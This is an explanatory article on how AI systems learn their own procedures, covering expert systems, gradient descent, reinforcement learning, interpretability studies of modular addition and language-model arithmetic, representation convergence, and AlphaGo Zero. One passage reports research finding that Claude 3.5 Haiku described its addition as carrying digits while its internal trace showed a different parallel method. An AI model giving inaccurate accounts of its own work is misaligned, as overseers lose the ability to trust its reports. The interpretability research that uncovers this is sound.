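# AI systems that learn their own ways of thinking, and how far they can be predicted and steered

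## What is programmed and what is learned in an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system follows a procedure to turn an input, such as a question, a photograph or a chess position, into an output, such as an answer, a label or a move. In some systems the procedure is *hand-specified*, meaning that people wrote it as rules, formulas or program steps. In others, people supply a goal and a means of learning, and the system acquires the procedure through a process called *training*. The chatbots now in wide use are mostly of the second kind, though people also designed a good deal of each one.

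An AI system might learn to think in ways that people do not, without its designers first working out those ways and writing them down. Silver and Sutton, two computer scientists known for their work on learning by trial and error, expect this to happen. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they forecast AI agents that reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience. They also write that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist", some of them in non-human languages, in a line quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. That line states an expectation and reports no result. Whether they are right matters to anyone who has to predict or control such a system, because there may be nobody who understands a procedure the system learned for itself.

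### Procedures that people write down

One way to give a computer expert judgement is to ask experts for their rules. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on which drugs to give a patient with a bacterial infection. Its builders called it an expert system, and their account, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them.

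Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives several of MYCIN's rules in English. Under Rule 37, if an organism's identity is uncertain and it is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, MYCIN concludes with a certainty of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The program mostly works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It picks out the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal and tries to establish their conditions, asking the physician for any data it lacks. The original version had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

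MYCIN could also show a physician the line of reasoning behind its advice. Its builders wanted this from the start, and they chose rules partly because the two specialists who supplied the medical knowledge could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. At each meeting, Shortliffe brought a working prototype and showed the specialists what followed from the rules they had stated. But using rules meant that every piece of medical knowledge in the program had to come from someone who could put it into words.

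Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by search. It tried out a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on many moves deep. It then scored the positions at the end of each line and chose the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an outsider, puts its speed at roughly 200 million positions a second. The scoring used about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, a rook blocked by a pawn of its own side earned about half the value of an open path if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's engineers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

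### Procedures that training finds

Addition makes a convenient small example. A programmer can write down the method that children learn at school: add the units, carry if necessary, add the tens. A learning system starts without it. Suppose that a very small one computes its answer to "a plus b" as

answer = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where w₁ and w₂ are its *parameters*, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both start at 0.5. Asked for 3 + 4, the system gives 3.5. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an answer is, here the square of the error: 3.5² = 12.25. *Gradient descent* is the usual method for reducing it. For each weight, the training program calculates how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

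new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The slopes here are −21 and −28. With a step size of 0.01 the weights become 0.71 and 0.78, the answer becomes 5.25, and the loss falls to about 3.06.

If the training program repeats this on 3 + 4 alone, the weights settle near 0.92 and 1.06. These weights correctly give 7 for 3 + 4 but give 10.26 for 10 + 1, so a perfect score on the training examples does not establish which procedure the system has learned. The error is a failure of *generalisation*, the term for how a system behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. Both weights reach 1, which is addition, only when the system trains on a more varied set of sums. The designer chose the form of the equation, the examples, the loss and the update rule, and training chose the weights.

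A neural network is a much larger arrangement of the same kind, with layers of weighted sums and a simple non-linear step between layers. The largest have many billions of weights. The numbers that pass between layers encode information about the input, and together they form the network's *representation* of it. In a network that learns to add written numbers, one of these internal values might rise whenever the units digits total ten or more. It would then encode a carry, although nobody had given the network that concept.

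A *language model* is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Designers first train it on a vast amount of human writing. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that the human author used. A model trained on many lines like "17 + 25 = 42" learns to continue "17 + 25 =" with "42". This stage produces a *base model* by imitation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Simon Willison quoted in October 2025, described current practice as "training by imitation of humans" and of the data they have put on the internet. But the text contains only the answer 42, and sometimes the working, not what happened in the writer's brain, so the model still has to develop its own internal method for producing the next word.

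In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system learns from the results of its actions, without any human examples. It acts, receives a score called a *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it. The rule it uses to choose its next action is its *policy*. A language model can serve as a policy in which each word is an action. Suppose the model writes eight attempts at 17 + 25. A checking program gives 1 to every attempt that ends in 42 and 0 to the rest, and the update makes the word choices in the successful attempts more likely. A reward that depends only on how an attempt ends is called an *outcome reward*.

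The model may write out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. To add 17 and 25, it might write "7 and 5 make 12, carry the 1" in one attempt, and in another add 20 to 25 and take away 3. The outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so both attempts earn the same reward, as does a muddled one that happens to end in 42. The system can therefore settle on a method that nobody showed it. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from results alone, starting from the rules of each game. The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, after a first stage of imitation.

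The combination is common, but some researchers regard the first stage as a handicap. Silver and Sutton wrote that the knowledge systems can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse (2025), *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to scale up reinforcement learning without any human data. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits him with proving that agents trained this way can develop non-human strategies for reasoning, but Sequoia is an investor in the company, so its announcement is weak evidence for such a large claim.

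### The child machine and the bitter lesson

The idea of training a machine instead of programming it is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he began by estimating how long it would take to write the program by hand. He doubted that it would need more than a billion binary digits of storage. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need about fifty years to write that much, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that the child's brain would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, change the design and try again, much as evolution does but faster.

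Part of the education would consist of rewards and punishments, which Turing defined much as a modern textbook does. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He noted that if the teacher has no other channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In the addition example, a mark of right or wrong carries at most one binary digit, whereas a worked solution carries far more. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in a symbolic language. The same limit helps explain why designers of language models usually begin with imitation, so that the model already produces some correct answers for rewards to reinforce.

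Turing also explained how a machine governed by fixed rules can change its rules by learning. The rules that learning changes hold only temporarily, while the rules for changing them stay fixed. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the small adding system, gradient descent changes w₁ and w₂ at every step using the same formula. Turing concluded that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but can still predict the pupil's behavior to some extent.

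He left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in. Nearly seventy years later, Sutton (2019) argued for simplicity in *The Bitter Lesson*, citing the field's history. In chess and Go, researchers put great effort into building human understanding of the game into their programs, but massive search, later combined with learning through self-play, overtook them. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with far fewer built-in assumptions performed much better than earlier systems that used hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

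Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning, keep improving. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then plateaus. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in "how we think we think". He recommends building in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human contribution had moved elsewhere. Image recognition, a leading example of learning, used convolutional networks, which people designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also chose the network's structure, arranged its training and labelled millions of images, and Brooks considered labelling "just as much building knowledge in" as writing a program. As an example of what happens when designers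 leave something out, he described a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. He argued that no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red.

Deep Blue, Sutton's first example, partly supports Brooks. Nielsen notes that it used thousands of chess features and calls it a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He also guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a system like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Sutton's claim that general methods win "ultimately" does not help a designer who has to choose a method for the next five years. Researchers quoted by Nielsen say that in some areas of physics, networks are close to hopeless unless someone builds in the problem's known symmetries.

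Brooks is right that no system starts from nothing, but his objection is weaker against the idea that a system can find its own way of thinking. Designers can put a lot of ingenuity into a system without writing the procedure it follows. For example, convolution builds in the assumption that position in the picture does not matter, but the network still has to learn what a stop sign looks like through training. Labels identify which training pictures show a stop sign, but they don't provide a method for recognising one.

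### Five things that a system can learn

How much of a system its designers leave unwritten depends on what the system learns. The table lists four things that designers fix in each of five cases. *Architecture* means the system's structure: the layers of a network, how they connect, and any program around it.

| What is learned | Architecture | Data | Objective | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
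| **Concepts**: internal representations of the input | Kind and size of network | Text or images, often with labels | A loss, such as prediction error | Gradient descent |
| **Strategies**: which action to take when | Network, often with a hand-written search | A game's rules or another environment, in which the system generates its own experience | Reward for winning or for reaching a goal | An RL method, usually with gradient descent |
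| **Reasoning procedures**: which steps to work through, in what order | A language model and a limit on the length of its working | Human text, then problems with checkable answers | Reward for a correct final answer | An RL method, usually with gradient descent |
| **Learning rules**: how a learner changes after new examples | The form that the learned rule can take | A collection of tasks | How well the learner does after learning | An outer procedure that improves the inner rule |
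| **Changes made during use**: new memories, weights or program code | Which parts may change | Access to users, tools or files, but seldom their exact content | A test or score, if there is one | When the system makes a change and whether it keeps it |

AI systems learn concepts, strategies and reasoning procedures with essentially the same update rule that adjusted the two weights in the adding system. A system can also learn an update rule through *meta-learning*, in which an outer loop of learning improves the way an inner loop learns. Designers still write the outer loop, so Turing's fixed rules still apply there.

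Designers have the least control over the data when a system changes during use, because they can inspect a training set before training starts but cannot inspect conversations that have not happened yet.

### Two pairs of ideas that come apart

A system can adapt during training without adapting during use, or adapt during use without any training. Once the adding system has learned its two weights, its designer can freeze them, and the system will keep adding in the same way. Many neural networks are used with frozen weights. A phone keyboard may have no training before it is sold and still adapt to its owner, because a programmer wrote a rule that counts the words the owner types and suggests the frequent ones. A language model with frozen weights can also adapt within a conversation. If a user shows it a few sums in an invented notation, it may continue in that notation, but it loses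 the skill when the conversation ends unless something stores it.

Sutton thinks freezing is a mistake. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They reason that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant correction. Continuous learning complicates testing before release. A test of a frozen system examines the same weights that people will use, but if the weights keep changing, the result describes the system as it was on the day of the test.

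Whether humans specified a system's way of thinking is a separate question from whether it resembles human thinking. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's search line by line, but no chess player examines 200 million positions a second. According to Sutton, some of the chess researchers whose approach had lost out complained that people did not play this way. Designers can therefore write down a non-human way of thinking, at least for a game with exact rules. Training can also produce methods that people already use. The first layer of an image network tends to learn filters that closely resemble the edge and texture detectors that engineers used to design by hand, and a network that learned to add by carrying the 1 would have rediscovered the method taught in primary school.

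Therefore, neither a procedure's origin nor its output is enough to tell how human it is. A strange answer can come from an ordinary method with a small fault, as the adding system's 10.26 did, and a chain of thought in fluent English can accompany an internal calculation that no person would carry out. To find out which method a network uses, someone has to examine the network itself.

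## How neural networks form their own concepts and calculation methods

A neural network may learn to add numbers without carrying. Researchers have examined the internal workings of several networks that learned addition to see which method they use. Most of the detailed work is on networks far smaller than a chatbot, trained on a task with so few possible inputs that researchers can check them all.

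### A network that adds by rotation

*Modular addition* is addition in which the count starts again after the highest number, as it does on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models, to do this with the numbers from 0 to 112. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, giving it the right answers but no formula, and kept the rest for testing.

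The trained network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

A network works with numbers, so it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. On a clock face, these give the height of the point above the centre and its distance to the right. Two identities from school trigonometry then produce the position of the sum:

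cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between neighboring numbers, which is 30° on the clock. For 9 + 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point 0.5 up and 0.87 to the right is 2 o'clock.

The network also scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a+b−c)). For 9 + 5 on a 12-number dial, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. On a dial of 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so their scores would be almost equal. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer next to it about −2.

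As a number runs from 0 to 112, its cosine on one of these circles rises and falls in a regular wave. Nanda and colleagues found such waves throughout the network. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency. They tested their explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

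The designers chose the network's layers, the training sums and a rule called *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, but nobody built trigonometry into the network. It found that method during training, though not immediately. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on most of the test sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*.

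Inside the network, the change was gradual. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 the circles took shape, while the test loss hardly moved. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss dropped. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, this sudden drop never happened. A network can therefore be most of the way to a new method before any test score shows it. Nanda and colleagues could track this progress only with measures they designed after working out the finished method, and even these did not let them predict when the drop would happen.

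A different type of network can learn the same trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of numbers also learned to encode the numbers as waves and combine them using these identities. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) suggests this is because addition gives the same result in either order and with any grouping. The paper derives mathematically that a network which has learned both properties will arrange its numbers along a closed curve. If so, the task strongly favours circles, whoever designs the network.

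### Two methods or one

A small change in design can still alter how the network uses its circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a dial of 59 numbers. They varied *attention*, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes to the next stage. Networks with normal attention added angles, a method the researchers call the Clock. When the researchers fixed attention so that both numbers always counted equally, the network used a different method, called the Pizza.

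The Pizza method starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to 7. For 1 + 1, it lies on the rim at 1. Both sums come to 2, and both midpoints lie on the line that joins 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the lines divide the dial into slices, and the network gets the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

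The midpoint doesn't determine the sum when two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

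Both kinds of network got every sum right, so nobody could have told them apart by checking their answers. As the researchers gradually increased attention, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that depended on their width. Only a minority of networks arranged the numbers in a neat circle. Among one-layer networks with perfect test scores, 34% met the researchers' strict criterion for a circle, compared with only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of how these networks did the sums to future work.

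McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. Their paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describes both as versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a loosely defined group, and the groups overlap at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies will grow only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and measurements on Clock, Pizza and simpler networks closely matched this.

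In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong's team had published. After the attention stage, the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern of activity as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Part of this disagreement is about how abstractly to describe a network's method. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures and so have very different machine code. Recognising a method in a new network requires the abstract description, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the details, because a method that uses midpoints has trouble with opposite numbers, while one that uses angles does not. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make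 a factual claim about what the published networks compute. If they are right, the original account of the Clock was wrong, even though the network had only one layer and the task was one that children can learn.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024 by the AI company Anthropic, where most of them worked. Most neurons in such a model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a *replacement model*, a second network trained to reproduce the activity of the first with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match something a person can name, such as "ends in 9". The researchers then traced how the features affect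 one another as the model answers a single question.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that activates another for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit step is familiar to the many people who have memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, but the method taught in school doesn't run a rough estimate alongside the exact calculation.

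The same 6-and-9 feature is active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding in the original model as well as in the replacement model.

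Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Yet the trace for this conversation contained the same parallel calculations as before. They explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Its explanations therefore may not match its calculations, and this one is better evidence of how people describe addition than of how the model does it.

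The example covers one sum in one model, so it does not establish how often such reports are wrong. That model gave its answer in a single word. The case is different when a model writes out its working first, because it can use the written steps to reach the answer.

### Finding a pattern and showing that the network uses it

It is easier to find information in a network than to show that the network relies on it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the encoding of the numbers contained six frequencies, but later stages made significant use of only five. A researcher who studied only the encoding would therefore have overstated how much of it the network used. Zhong and colleagues found three clearly visible extra circles in their Pizza network that contributed little. The network reached 99.7% accuracy with only the three main circles and 16.7% with only the extra ones.

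To show that a pattern matters, researchers change it and observe the effect. They tested the small network this way by deleting frequencies. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Such an experiment can show that an internal step affects the answer, but it can't rule out that other steps also contribute. In the Dallas example, the researchers found a direct route to the answer alongside the two-step route through Texas.

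Such experiments can prove less about larger networks. Nanda and colleagues could compare their formula with the network's output on all 12,769 sums, but nobody can list everything a user might type into a chatbot. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their replacement model also omits the workings of attention. When they traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, their method could not detect one crucial connection because it ran through attention. Circuit tracing can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Researchers have also begun to train models to translate activations into text, and they face the same problem of checking whether the descriptions are true.

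### Whether separate networks learn the same concepts

The experiment on the opposite of "small" also showed that a network can form a concept that does not belong to any one language. Lindsey and colleagues asked the question in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups they had identified were active in all three. The languages overlapped most in the middle layers, and they overlapped more than in a smaller model.

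Huh and colleagues (2024) made a much bolder proposal about separate networks, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. As quoted in *MAME*, a study that compares human and machine vision, it holds that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences would be different shadows of the same world, and more capable models would come closer to representing the world itself. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea by treating brain activity as a third shadow. If the hypothesis is right, findings about one network should carry over to others, and very capable systems should be less likely to develop concepts that people cannot understand.

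One test of how similarly two models represent the same items compares each item's nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For each photograph, researchers list the ten others closest to it in the vision model's representation, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the overall arrangement of all the items at once. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement between models grows as the models improve.

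Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates these scores. Representations with more dimensions score higher on measures like CKA even if they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a lucky match and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, repeated the procedure, and counted only the agreement above the level found with shuffled items. The convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. With the photographs and captions, for example, both models may place a beagle near a terrier, but at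 different distances.

In defence of the stronger claim, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the search over layers can itself make overall convergence disappear, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

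Vision and language models agree only to a limited extent about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that their agreement drops as the collection of images and captions grows. The models nearly agree on broad classes but order the items within a class differently. The paper also finds that agreement levels off for recent language models, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it keeps rising when the captions are informative enough. Both papers find that a vision model and a language model agree less than two models of the same kind.

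A more radical objection is that some of the similarity exists before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes representations less similar. But CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the figures are stronger evidence that networks can score highly without training than that training reduces similarity. The paper also finds that similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input and does not extend to the layers that turn it into a decision.

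*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge on similar representations "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The models may also agree partly because they learn from text and photographs produced by people, and so share human habits of description as well as facts about the world.

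The best-supported claim is that different models increasingly place the same things near each other in their internal representations. We can infer little from this about how they reason. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both placed their numbers on circles, and the dispute about them is over what calculations they did next.

### Where human and machine judgements differ

Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared vision models with people directly. People saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out. A model's odd one out was the image furthest from the other two in its representation. Random guessing would match the majority human choice a third of the time.

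The gap was widest when the three images came from very different categories. In those cases, the models matched the human majority 36% to 57% of the time, while people agreed with one another 62% of the time. For example, an ordinary image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas a person would group lizards with other animals. Most models also fell short on fine distinctions within a category, but models trained to classify images did about as well as people when two images belonged to the same category and the third did not. Google's general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at most slightly better than the best vision models, so training on language as well as images had not closed the gap in systems of that time.

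Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to close this gap. They adjusted one large vision model to fit an existing set of human odd-one-out judgements, used this "teacher" to label a vast number of new image triplets, and trained other models on the labels. On the very different categories, these models' agreement with the majority human choice rose to between 66% and 69%. This is higher than the agreement between individual people, because any one person often differs from the majority. The models also became less certain about triplets that took people longer to judge. They learned better from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and their accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

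These results count against the strong version of the Platonic hypothesis. Before the extra training, models with different training objectives had dissimilar representations. Learning from human judgements made those representations much more alike, so capability alone does not explain why these models converged. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that at least some of the machines' unusual groupings were mistakes rather than better groupings that people had missed.

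Odd-one-out tests cannot show that a model makes its choice the way a person does. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, many networks matched human behaviour well, but the match was closest in the final layer for some types of network and in the middle layers for others. *MAME* found that a network resembled human vision in its higher-level features but differed from it in the early stages of processing. The paper describes this as surprising, because the early stages are the part that engineers originally modelled on the visual cortex.

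## Strategies learned through self-play and search

A program that plays a board game has to choose moves as well as represent positions. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing enemy stones by enclosing them. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go partly from human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and improved only by playing against itself, without using any human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

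### How the program improves on its own first guess

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each combine a neural network with a search procedure that people wrote. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also outputs a *value*, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

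The search then explores what might follow. In each trial, called a simulation, it plays out a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to its running average for every move along the line. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. That is far too few to try every continuation, so at each step the search follows the move with the highest score:

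score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. P is the probability the network first gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total visits are the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. A favoured move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and N = 60, so it scores 0.50 + 0.40 × 10/61 = 0.566. A neglected move has Q = 0.48, P = 0.05 and N = 4, so it scores 0.48 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.58. The search tries the neglected move next. If that trial leaves its Q at 0.48, its score drops to 0.564 and the search returns to the favoured move. The network's first guess therefore matters most early on, and evidence from the simulations gradually outweighs it.

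The program then uses the search to train the network. In the example, the network gave the favoured move a probability of 40%, but the search spent 60% of its visits on it. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's first guess in such a position moves towards 60%. Because the search has looked ahead, its choice is usually much stronger than the guess it started from. When the game ends, its result becomes the target for the value of every position that occurred in it. A single loss combines the two aims:

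loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + weight penalty

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value that the network predicted. The sum runs over all the moves, where π is a move's share of the search's visits and p is the probability that the network gave it. This part of the loss is large when the network gave little probability to a move that the search visited often. The penalty keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of games, so AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher" (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). In that round the search starts from better guesses and produces better targets, and the cycle repeats.

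This arrangement eases the problem Turing noticed with rewards. The result of a long game gives the network very little information, but the search provides a detailed target for every move.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games and included hand-designed features. Master had won all 60 online games it played against top professionals.

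Silver and colleagues also measured how much of this strength came from the network alone. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. The full program had a rating of 5,185. When the network played its most probable move without any search, its rating was 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Training had therefore put a great deal of Go strategy into the weights, but AlphaGo Zero's full strength still depended heavily on a search its designers wrote.

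### What the designers supplied, and what MuZero learned

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go, including the legal moves in each position and the method of scoring. They matched the shape of the network's input to the board's grid, and built in the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. They tuned the search settings automatically. They also chose the objective, rewarding the program only for winning.

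AlphaZero removed the assumption about symmetry, which doesn't hold in chess because pawns move only forwards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves. They trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method can also be strong.

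AlphaZero's main opponent in chess was Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016. Stockfish, like Deep Blue before it, evaluated positions with hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero used none of these. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search towards a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues describe this as arguably a more human-like way to search.

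AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to work out what position each move in its search would lead to. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned a substitute for the rules. It turned the current position into a set of internal numbers, and a second learned component predicted how those numbers would change after each possible move. The search ran on these predictions. MuZero's designers still wrote the search, told the program which moves were legal in the actual position, and supplied the rewards. The internal numbers only had to be good enough to predict rewards, values and promising moves, so the program could represent the game in any form that served that purpose, even one that did not describe a board.

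### Better predictions of human moves, worse play

Silver and colleagues compared learning from people with learning from self-play by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and AlphaGo Zero's network matched it 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

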